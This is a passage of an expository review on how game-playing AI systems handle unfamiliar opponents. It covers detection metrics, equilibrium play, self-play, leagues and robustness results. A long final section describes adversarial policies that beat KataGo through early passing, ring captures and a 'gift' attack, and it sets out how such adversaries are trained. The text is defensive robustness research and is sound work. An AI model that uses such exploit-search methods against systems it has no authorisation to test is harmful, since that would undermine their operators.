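Three metrics cover detection. *CDT* is the share of correctly detected trials, those in which the agent raises its first alarm after the novelty arrives. *FP* is the share of trials with at least one false alarm before the novelty arrives. *FN-CDT* is the average number of novel versions that pass before the alarm in correctly detected trials. Suppose that, out of ten trials, an agent raises the alarm too early in one, never raises it in two, and detects the novelty correctly in seven, after missing an average of four novel versions. Its CDT is 0.7, its FP is 0.1 and its FN-CDT is 4. FN-CDT needs to be read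 alongside CDT, because an agent that notices only obvious changes will have a low FN-CDT.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If a trial has 10 ordinary versions followed by 90 novel ones, an agent that reports novelty throughout is right 90% of the time without having detected anything. Its CDT is correctly zero.

Two metrics cover how well the agent copes. Holder and colleagues define them in terms of average performance P, where "post" means after the novelty and "pre" before it:

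NRP = P(agent, post) / P(baseline, pre)

PTI = P(agent, post) / [P(agent, post) + P(baseline, post)]

Novelty reaction performance (*NRP*) compares the agent's performance after a novelty is introduced with a good baseline system's performance before it. A value of 1 means full recovery to that level. Performance task improvement (*PTI*) compares the agent with the baseline after the novelty, and 0.5 means that they do equally well. If the baseline's win rate falls from 80% to 40% after the novelty and the agent wins 60% of its games, the agent has made up half of the drop. Its NRP is 60/80 = 0.75, and its PTI is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6.

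Other invented agents, measured against the same baseline, show what the two numbers can hide.

| Agent | Wins before | Wins after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent in the example | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Agent that was stronger to begin with | 90% | 72% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Agent that the novelty doesn't affect | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The third agent lost 18 points and may not have adapted at all, but it scores better than the second because NRP doesn't include the agent's own record before the change. The fourth didn't need to adapt. Holder and colleagues report finding such agents, whose approach happened not to depend on what had changed. PTI has a different weakness, which is that an agent that wins 1% of its games gets a perfect 1 if the baseline wins none.

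The programme therefore also calculated both metrics over the first tenth of the novel versions in a trial, and PTI over the last tenth. An agent that wins 40% at the start and 80% at the end could have the same overall average as one that wins 60% throughout, but its PTI rises from 0.5 to 0.67 while the other's stays at 0.6. Only the first agent has shown adaptation. If an early defeat ends the contest, the early score may be the only one that matters.

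Papers don't all calculate NRP the same way, so their scores may not be directly comparable. Pinto and colleagues define it as the agent's later performance divided by the sum of that performance and the baseline's earlier performance. In the example, this gives 60/(80 + 60), or 0.43 instead of 0.75. They also point out that some novelties make a task easier and others make the old level of performance impossible, so an NRP of 0.75 could be poor in one case and the best possible in another. Holder and colleagues add that the programme found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

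Secrecy also made the results difficult for outside reviewers to verify. The surprise was incomplete, because Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know a trial will contain only one change and that the change will last. A human opponent may change tactics more than once, and may drop a trick as soon as the other side has adjusted to it.

### An average says little about an opponent who searches

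Nearly every figure so far is an average over cases that the evaluators chose. The test measures Σ qᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the system's score against opponent i and qᵢ is how often that opponent appears in the test. An opponent who finds a case where the system fails can keep returning to it, both in games and against the classifiers in the previous section. Such an opponent pushes the score towards the smallest sᵢ, whatever the weights qᵢ.

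More testing of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If a policy beats 1,000 opponents picked at random from some population, a tester can be 95% confident that it would lose to fewer than about 0.3% of that population. This figure doesn't measure how hard the losing cases are to find, and it doesn't cover opponents outside the population, the ones a defender worries about when tactics are new.

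Average and worst-case performance can differ widely even when no opponent is searching for weaknesses. In one of the WILDS datasets, models must recognise abusive online comments, some of which mention particular demographic groups. Accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% for the worst group. Training that put extra weight on the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. However, the method needs a list of the groups in advance, and such a list wouldn't include an opponent's new tactics.

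A fixed collection of hard cases cannot replace searching for cases that are hard for the system being tested. ImageNet-A, for example, is a set of photographs that one particular network had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than that network scored close to chance on the set, while scores rose steeply among stronger models. The photographs were near the worst case for that network but much less so for its successors.

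The quantity to estimate is *exploitability*, which is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent can win against a fixed policy. Theory for the corresponding problem in classification is recent. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies learning across domains chosen by an adversary and proves nearly matching lower and upper bounds on the number of examples needed. In practice, researchers estimate a game-playing system's exploitability by training an adversary against it and measuring how much the adversary wins. A failed search is only limited evidence of low exploitability, since a longer search, or one that starts from a different idea, might still succeed.

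## Strategies and training that prepare for unknown opponents

Game theory offers one full guarantee against tactics that nobody has used before. It applies to two-player *zero-sum* games, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has a *value*, v, the average result that the first player can secure however well the second one plays. Write u(σ, τ) for the first player's average winnings when the first player follows strategy σ and the opponent follows τ. An equilibrium strategy σ* satisfies

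u(σ*, τ) ≥ v for every τ

"Every τ" includes all the strategies that the rules allow, whether or not anyone has ever tried them. The player doesn't have to recognise a new tactic or work out a reply to it, because no tactic can push the average below v. Any other strategy can fall short of v, and in this notation its exploitability is

exploitability(σ) = v − (the lowest u(σ, τ) that any τ can force)

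### Profit against safety

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If an opponent's record shows 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a game for as long as the opponent keeps to those frequencies, because paper beats rock and loses to scissors. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, paper loses every game. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability earns 0 on average against any opponent, which is the value of the game.

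| Strategy | Against the record | Against all scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.3 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper half the time, otherwise a random move | +0.15 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who plays paper with probability p, and otherwise picks at random, gains an average of 0.3p against the opponent's recorded play but risks losing p. If the only danger is a switch to scissors, favouring paper gains on average when the chance of that switch is below about 23%. The player can't estimate that chance from the record, because it contains no games from after the switch.

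Uniform play also fails to exploit weak opponents, and only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. Equilibrium play does better in larger games, where opponents make outright mistakes. The poker program Libratus relied heavily on regret minimisation, a method that adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies it produces approaches an equilibrium. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus outplayed human champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not then part of top-level poker.

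### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee holds only for exactly two players with opposed interests. Equilibrium rules out gains only by a single player who deviates, so in a larger game, players who coordinate may still gain at another's expense. Suppose that three players each show heads or tails, and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But two of them can secretly agree to show the same side as each other, picking it at random each round. The third is then the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average.

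When players' interests partly coincide, a game may have several equilibria whose strategies don't work together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who has learned one convention crashes into one who has learned the other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) warns that agents trained against equilibrium strategies in such games overfit to one equilibrium.

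The protection is also lost if the model of the rules is wrong. Some children play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Against someone who always plays the well, a player who still picks evenly among the three old moves loses an average of a third of a point per game, because "every τ" covered only strategies that use those three moves. The missile whose range grew from 50 to 60 km is the same kind of surprise, and an equilibrium computed for the old range comes with no guarantee for the new one.

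### A rule that training failed to find

For most games of interest, nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, so researchers train a network and hope it comes close. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it does in a game with a known perfect strategy. An attacker has pieces on a ladder of K levels. Each turn, the attacker splits them into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and the surviving group moves up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level K.

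A piece at level l has weight 2^−(K−l), which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. The perfect defender destroys whichever group has the larger total weight. If the total starts below 1, the surviving group weighs less than ½. The survivors then move up a level, which doubles their weight, so the new total is still below 1. A piece at the top would weigh 1 on its own, so none ever gets there. The argument holds however the attacker splits the pieces, so the rule works against every attacker, including ones nobody has thought of.

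Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against an attacker that played optimally, from starting positions with a total of 0.95. The defenders did well against that attacker but clearly worse against an unfamiliar one that is easier to beat in theory. The perfect rule is a simple weighted sum, which the networks could easily represent, but they had learned something else that beat the training opponent. Defenders performed much better when the attacker was learning at the same time.

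### Self-play and cycles

In *self-play*, an agent's training opponent is a copy of the agent itself.

1. A network starts with random moves, or with moves imitated from human games.
2. It plays many games against its copy.
3. Training raises the probability of moves that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others.
4. The copy receives the new weights, and the games resume.

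In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the agent does, so the agent always has a challenging partner and needs no human examples. The weakness is that each version only has to beat the one before it. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent favours rock, its successor learns to favour paper, the next favours scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats its predecessor, yet the last is no better than the first. In a complicated game, an agent may cycle like this for a long time and forget how to beat strategies that its current partner doesn't use, which leaves it unprepared for an outsider who does use them.

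Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents that learn with a single partner come to depend on that partner. They trained pairs of agents at laser tag, in which players on a small map score by hitting each other with light beams, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Then they paired agents from different runs. On the simplest map, the pair's total score fell 34%, from 30.4 to 20.0. On a map that hid more from the players, it fell 72%, from 20.2 to 5.7. The new partners had trained in exactly the same way, so even small differences from the familiar partner were enough to lower scores substantially. In two other games, where the agents had little need to react to each other, scores barely changed.

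Training an agent against its past versions is a simple way to prepare it for varied opponents. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a way to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide range of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

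### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more systematic method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which builds up a population of policies:

1. Start with one policy per player, usually random play.
2. Play all the policies against each other and enter the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game, in which a move is the choice of a policy, and compute a good mixture for each player, such as the equilibrium.
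4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against an opponent who draws from that mixture.
5. Add it to the population and return to step 2.

Suppose the population for rock-paper-scissors starts with "always rock". The best reply is "always paper". In the game with just those two policies, the equilibrium is to choose paper every time, and the best reply to that is "always scissors". With all three policies, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything against it. PSRO stops at this point because it replies to a mixture of the policies it has kept, whereas self-play would have gone back to rock.

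*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, states that PSRO reaches an equilibrium when it solves the small game exactly and finds exact best replies. A trained network provides only an approximate best reply, which may miss the strongest attack. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) adds that the guarantees don't hold beyond two-player zero-sum games. PSRO can also require a lot of computation. The population may have to include every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing the games needed to fill the table as the largest part of the method's computation.

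A parallel version of PSRO that uses fewer computing resources cut the losses at laser tag from 34% to 5.5% on the simplest map and from 72% to 15% on the hardest. Lanctot and colleagues also compared both versions with a method that trains against the plain average of all past policies, using Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. The averaging method eventually reached lower exploitability, but PSRO won more from weak fixed opponents, probably because its training had included exploiting particular flaws. Choosing between these training methods therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing between paper and uniform play, because one option gains more from weak opponents and the other is harder to exploit.

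### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players manage an economy and fight battles with unit types that counter each other much as in rock-paper-scissors. For a demonstration against professionals in January 2019, DeepMind (2019) trained a league of agents and used an equilibrium mixture to select which ones would play. The professionals faced several different agents and won one of eleven games.

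The final version of the system, AlphaStar, added agents whose job was to find weaknesses. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three roles:

- **Main agents** play against themselves and everyone else in the league. They become the finished product.
- **Main exploiters** play only against current and past main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** play against the whole league, to find weaknesses that all its members share.

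The league keeps frozen copies of its members, so a main agent still faces attacks that worked in the past. Both kinds of exploiter periodically reset to the network trained on human games, so they start their search again instead of refining one attack. In a second post that year, DeepMind (2019) explained that exploiters serve to expose the main agent's flaws and need not beat every opponent. Training exploiters approximates PSRO's search for a best reply, but the league trains many agents at once and doesn't solve for an exact equilibrium.

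*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank and a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Human players still found uncommon counter-strategies that worked against its main agent, perhaps because the exploiters were too weak. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of a similar league, AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with its main agent as training went on. The later human successes suggest that these exploiters missed some weaknesses, so an exploiter's repeated losses don't necessarily mean that few weaknesses remain.

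### What the public found in OpenAI Five

Before OpenAI Five went through a much larger public test, it showed a possible weakness in August 2018. It won a best-of-three match against a team in the top 0.05% of players, but OpenAI (2018) reports that it lost the third game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes (the characters a team controls) for it. That line-up was probably both weaker and less familiar to the system than usual, and one game isn't enough to tell which explains the loss.

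In April 2019, after beating the reigning world champions, OpenAI let anyone play the system online for four days, partly to look for exploits. The system won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a 99.4% win rate. Packt Hub notes that humans abandoned 3,140 of those games. Excluding those games, the win rate was 99.0%. GamesBeat reports that it took humans 459 games to get their first win.

The losses were clustered. ONE Esports reports that one team won ten games in a row by consistently split-pushing, which means spreading out to attack different parts of the map instead of fighting as a group. If every team had an independent 1% chance of winning each game, the probability of ten straight wins would be one in 10²⁰, so this team had clearly found a real weakness, which barely shows in the overall win rate.

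OpenAI drew a more favourable conclusion, quoted in *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*, that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed bots have. Both readings fit the results. Split-pushing took skill and coordination, and most teams had no success. Self-play had made exploits rare and hard to carry out, but it had not removed them. Adversaries later found some in KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

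### DeepNash and learning that settles

DeepNash changes the learning process to stop it from cycling through strategies, rather than collecting opponents to train against. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues built it for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The game has about 10⁶⁶ possible arrangements, far too many to search through.

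The method adds a charge to the ordinary reward. If π(a) is the probability of the action the agent takes and π_ref(a) is its probability under a fixed reference policy, then

new reward = reward − η log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + (the same term for the opponent's action)

where η sets the size of the charge. An agent pays for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and it collects when its opponent does the same. Learning on this modified game always settles at a single point, because a certain measure of distance from that point keeps shrinking. The point isn't yet an equilibrium of the real game. It becomes the next reference policy, and the process repeats. In small games, the sequence of points provably approaches an equilibrium.

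Matching pennies illustrates the process. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, and at equilibrium both show heads half the time. Perolat and colleagues start with a reference policy of 99.9% heads for both players and set η to 0.2. The first round settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Applying the same equations again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives about 48% and 50%. With ordinary learning, the players would keep circling the equilibrium, as one shifts towards heads, the other shifts towards tails, the first follows, and so on.

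DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego matches against strong human players on the Gravon games site, which put it third in the all-time ranking. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs, none of which it had met in training. It varied its hidden starting setups enough that a counter was difficult to prepare, and it occasionally left its flag without the usual bombs around it.

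Even a player using an exact equilibrium strategy would lose a few games. One program beat DeepNash in 2.1% of games, mostly by using a high-ranking piece to make early captures, a gamble that usually fails. The guarantee covers only the average result over many games, so an equilibrium player could still lose a contest that happens only once.

How close DeepNash came to an equilibrium is unknown. Measuring its exploitability would require finding the best possible reply to its strategy, which takes too much computation in Stratego. Humans also had little time to study it during the fifty matches, which were played over two weeks, although a former world champion had helped the developers find weaknesses in earlier versions. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents a stronger player, Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search during the game. It beat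 the most decorated human Stratego player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

An agent doesn't always need an elaborate training population to become this strong. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play an online strategy game with hidden information, using plain self-play without a league or human data. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The agent is clearly the better player, but the humans won about a quarter of the games in the first series and a third in the second, and we can't tell from the scores whether they were exploiting a repeatable weakness.

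### Trials against unfamiliar opponents

Strong results against human champions reflect both skill and generalisation, which makes the two hard to separate. Several smaller studies tested generalisation more directly by pitting agents against opponents kept out of training.

Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *OPtions as REsponses*, turned rock-paper-scissors into a game in which two players walk around a grid, seeing only a small area, and collect rocks, papers and scissors. When one player tags the other, the game compares their collections by the usual rules. A good player scouts to see which items are missing, infers what the opponent is collecting, and gathers the item that beats it. The researchers trained separate agents, each specialising in one item, and reserved them for the test.

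Standard agents learned to beat these specialists when they could practise against them, but did barely better than chance after self-play alone. The new design, OPRE, has a high-level part that estimates the opponent's hidden situation and chooses a response, and a low-level part that carries out the response. During training, OPRE had access in hindsight to what the opponent had seen, so it could distinguish a wrong guess about the opponent from a poorly executed response. It won most of its encounters with the held-out specialists, though by smaller margins than agents that had practised against them. It collected a cautious mixture of items, which suits a strong opponent, but collecting only paper would have earned more against a rock specialist.

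OPRE comes closer than the standard agents to using an abstract feature, what the opponent has committed to. However, the novelty was modest, because rock, paper and scissors were all part of the training game and only the specialists' exclusive use of one of them was new.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *FormulaZero*, let a racing car revise its view of the opponent during the race. Self-play first produces a library of driving styles. On the track, the car keeps a probability for each style and updates it from the other car's movements. It evaluates each manoeuvre under a somewhat pessimistic version of those probabilities:

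robust cost = the largest Σ qᵢcᵢ for any probabilities q close enough to the current beliefs

where cᵢ is the cost of the manoeuvre if the opponent drives in style i.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that overtaking carries a penalty of 1 against a cautious driver and 10 against an aggressive one, while staying behind carries a penalty of 4 either way. If the car estimates a 20% chance that the driver is aggressive, overtaking has an expected penalty of 2.8, which is better than staying behind. A robust car that allows for a chance as high as 40% calculates 4.6 and stays behind. After several corners, evidence about the driver may lower the estimate to 2%. With the measure of closeness that Sinha and colleagues use, the same robustness setting then allows for only about 9%, so the expected penalty falls to 1.8 and the car overtakes.

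They tested the car in simulation against two hand-designed opponents whose strategies were not in the library, with 180 races for each entry below.

| Unfamiliar opponent | Robustness | Win rate without adaptation | Win rate with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner that predicts the other car's path | Low | 0.633 | 0.683 |
| | High | 0.483 | 0.717 |
| Lane switcher | Low | 0.494 | 0.589 |
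| | High | 0.572 | 0.739 |

Adaptation helped significantly at the high setting, but the differences at the low setting could be due to chance. Sinha and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that an opponent who matches nothing in the library keeps the car's beliefs uncertain, and that this uncertainty helps it plan for surprises. The opponents never adapted in return, so the results don't show what would happen if one tried to mislead the car during the first lap.

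A much simpler comparison shows how badly an agent can fail without varied practice. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one simulated robot controller only against a competition's baseline program, which it beat by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. Orsula trained a second controller against a changing pool of up to 25 opponents, including earlier versions of itself with aggressive, defensive and balanced styles. The second controller beat the baseline by only 6.1 to 0.2 but beat the first controller 14.3 to 0.7, so choosing between them by their scores against the baseline would have picked the weaker one.

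Both controllers learned a model of the game and practised on sequences the model generated. Orsula had hoped that this imagined play would prepare even the first controller for new strategies, but it did not. A model learned from games against one opponent gives little experience of how others might play.

Self-play can leave agents with weaknesses that don't show up in games against other trained agents, as Ananda Kumar (2026) found in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, a study of the card game Exploding Kittens. Agents trained against a mix of fixed opponents and a growing number of their own past versions. One training recipe required at least 40% of opponent selections to come from the fixed group. Its agents did best against all four outside players (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models), but finished 17.7th out of 20 on average against the other trained agents. The two language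 models won 7.3% of their games against these agents, compared with 14.8% against agents from an otherwise identical recipe without the minimum.

The language models were the only unfamiliar opponents, because the random player and the rule-based program belonged to the fixed group used in training. The language models were also weak, so the study is poor evidence about how agents would handle a strong opponent with a new idea. Each recipe was run with only one random seed. Still, an agent's rank within the league was almost unrelated to its rank against the language models (the correlation was −0.12), and in 15% of the trios among the top 20, each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the other. The league champion, which came from a different recipe and beat all 19 of its rivals, won 92.2% of its games against the language models, a statistical tie with the best score of 92.8%. An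 agent can therefore be strong against both league opponents and unfamiliar ones, but a developer can't identify such agents from league results alone.

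## How opponents found losing positions in superhuman Go programs

A league or a public trial exposes a weakness only if some opponent happens to find it. Researchers can also search for one deliberately by training an adversary against the finished program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their adversary won nearly every game against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays far better than any human, but it lost to beginners.

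### Go and KataGo

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty intersections next to a group are its *liberties*. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and a row of two stones has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for every intersection its stones occupy and every empty intersection that only its stones surround.

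When two groups hem each other in, the one with more liberties usually captures the other, so strong play depends on counting liberties correctly.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search, Monte Carlo tree search, then explores possible continuations. At each of its own turns in a continuation, it follows the move with the highest

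average estimate + α × (network's probability for the move) × √N / (1 + n)

where N counts the continuations explored so far from this position, n counts those that began with this move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the other side. After a set number of *visits*, meaning positions added to the tree, KataGo tends to play the move it has explored most. It trains by self-play, in which the network learns to predict both the search's choices and the winner.

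Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network alone plays like a weak professional, and that the program becomes superhuman at slightly over 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 points above the best human's.

### Training an adversary against a frozen copy

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its developers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they couldn't see or change its weights. They kept most of KataGo's training method and changed three parts.

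- **The opponent.** The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- **The search.** Ordinary search assumes that the opponent would choose as the searcher would. The adversary's search instead queried the victim's network at each of the victim's turns and drew a reply from the probabilities it gave. It could therefore find moves that a good player would punish but KataGo would not.
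- **The curriculum.** A network with random weights loses every game to KataGo and gets little to learn from. The adversary therefore began against an early, weak version without search. It moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed 50%, and later 75%. After it reached the latest network, the researchers raised the victim's search in steps to 131,072 visits.

Querying only the victim's network doesn't accurately predict the moves of a victim that also searches. Running the victim's full search at each of its turns within the adversary's search would be exact, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits.

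The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left stones scattered through KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed with an estimated winning chance above 99.5%. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the scattered stones stopped the territory from counting, so KataGo lost. The adversary won 99.9% of games against the network alone, but it lost its next 1,000 games after a hand-written rule banned KataGo from passing too early. Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched program, and the second adversary found a much deeper flaw.

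### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the ring.

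In one analysed game, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have rescued the ring with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

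To test whether the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in each position so that the ring no longer closed. The best next move and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score barely changed, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Both boards are equally odd, so the general oddness of the position can't explain the error.

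| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation and less than 2% of the games used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

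### What more search can and can't fix

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more. Part of that fall may occur because deeper search makes KataGo behave less like the adversary's model of it, and so makes it harder to exploit, rather than because its judgement improves. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the search on fixed positions. A Go expert on the team picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

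Those positions came from an older adversary that had trained against opponents using little search. The final adversary set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less. The team also took five positions from games KataGo lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

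Search has this limit because it uses the network both to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the capture lies further ahead than the search reaches, the network misjudges the position at the end of every line of play in the same way. Even ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so searching enough to escape these traps isn't practical.

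### People beat the adversary and copied its method

A member of the team who was new to Go beat the adversary in both of their games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost any regular player beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary was handicapped against people because its search still modeled their replies as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

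Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo run by other people. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a large enough advantage that a human professional could expect to beat anyone. The method also worked against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits. Since a person could learn the method from game records and apply it to new games, it must be a general strategy and not a memorised sequence of moves.

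The flaw isn't unique to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. These rates are low, but a player of beginner strength should win almost no games against either program.

### Training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's developer, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary's win rate against the network without search had fallen from 100% to 5.9%, and it won none of 400 games when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the new network. Its win rate rose back to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but now built them at the side of the board instead of in the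 corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two later versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. One new adversary, again using rings, beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and in 27% when it used 65,536.

Another adversary used a different attack, called the "gift" attack, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Most rule sets forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids.

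The gift attack's success drops steeply above about 1,024 visits because the resulting loss comes within a few moves, where a modest search can find it, while a ring of stones can be captured much later. Pelrine could copy the gift attack against the network without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has a record of his successful game.

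In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the first adversary's win rate fell to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary for the equivalent of 293 days on a single V100 graphics processor. It built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

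That was the newest network they attacked. The KataGo project had already begun releasing larger, stronger networks, and these results don't show whether those or any later networks have the same weakness.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had to wait for someone to discover each attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by training both the defender and the adversary. They started with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary to beat the improved defender.

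With a little search, each defender usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. The ninth and last adversary still won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Each adversary used another variation on the ring, with a different size, location or inner group.

The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had never met the intermediate defenders. Both found rings of their own and won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made the program harder to beat when it searched. They also weakened its ordinary play somewhat. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits.

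### A different kind of network

All the programs known to be vulnerable, including the commercial programs Golaxy and FineArt, appear to use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at about 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

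The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits, without training against it. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers also constructed a position on a small 11 × 11 board that contains a ring but is winning for Black. With 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

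### Why fixed attacks were cheap to stop and new ones weren't

An attacker with as much computing power as the defender could train a second KataGo and expect to win about half the games. A high win rate therefore shows a weakness only if the attacker used much less computing power than the defender. The last column below gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of the defender's.

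| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | Last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round defender | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
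| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

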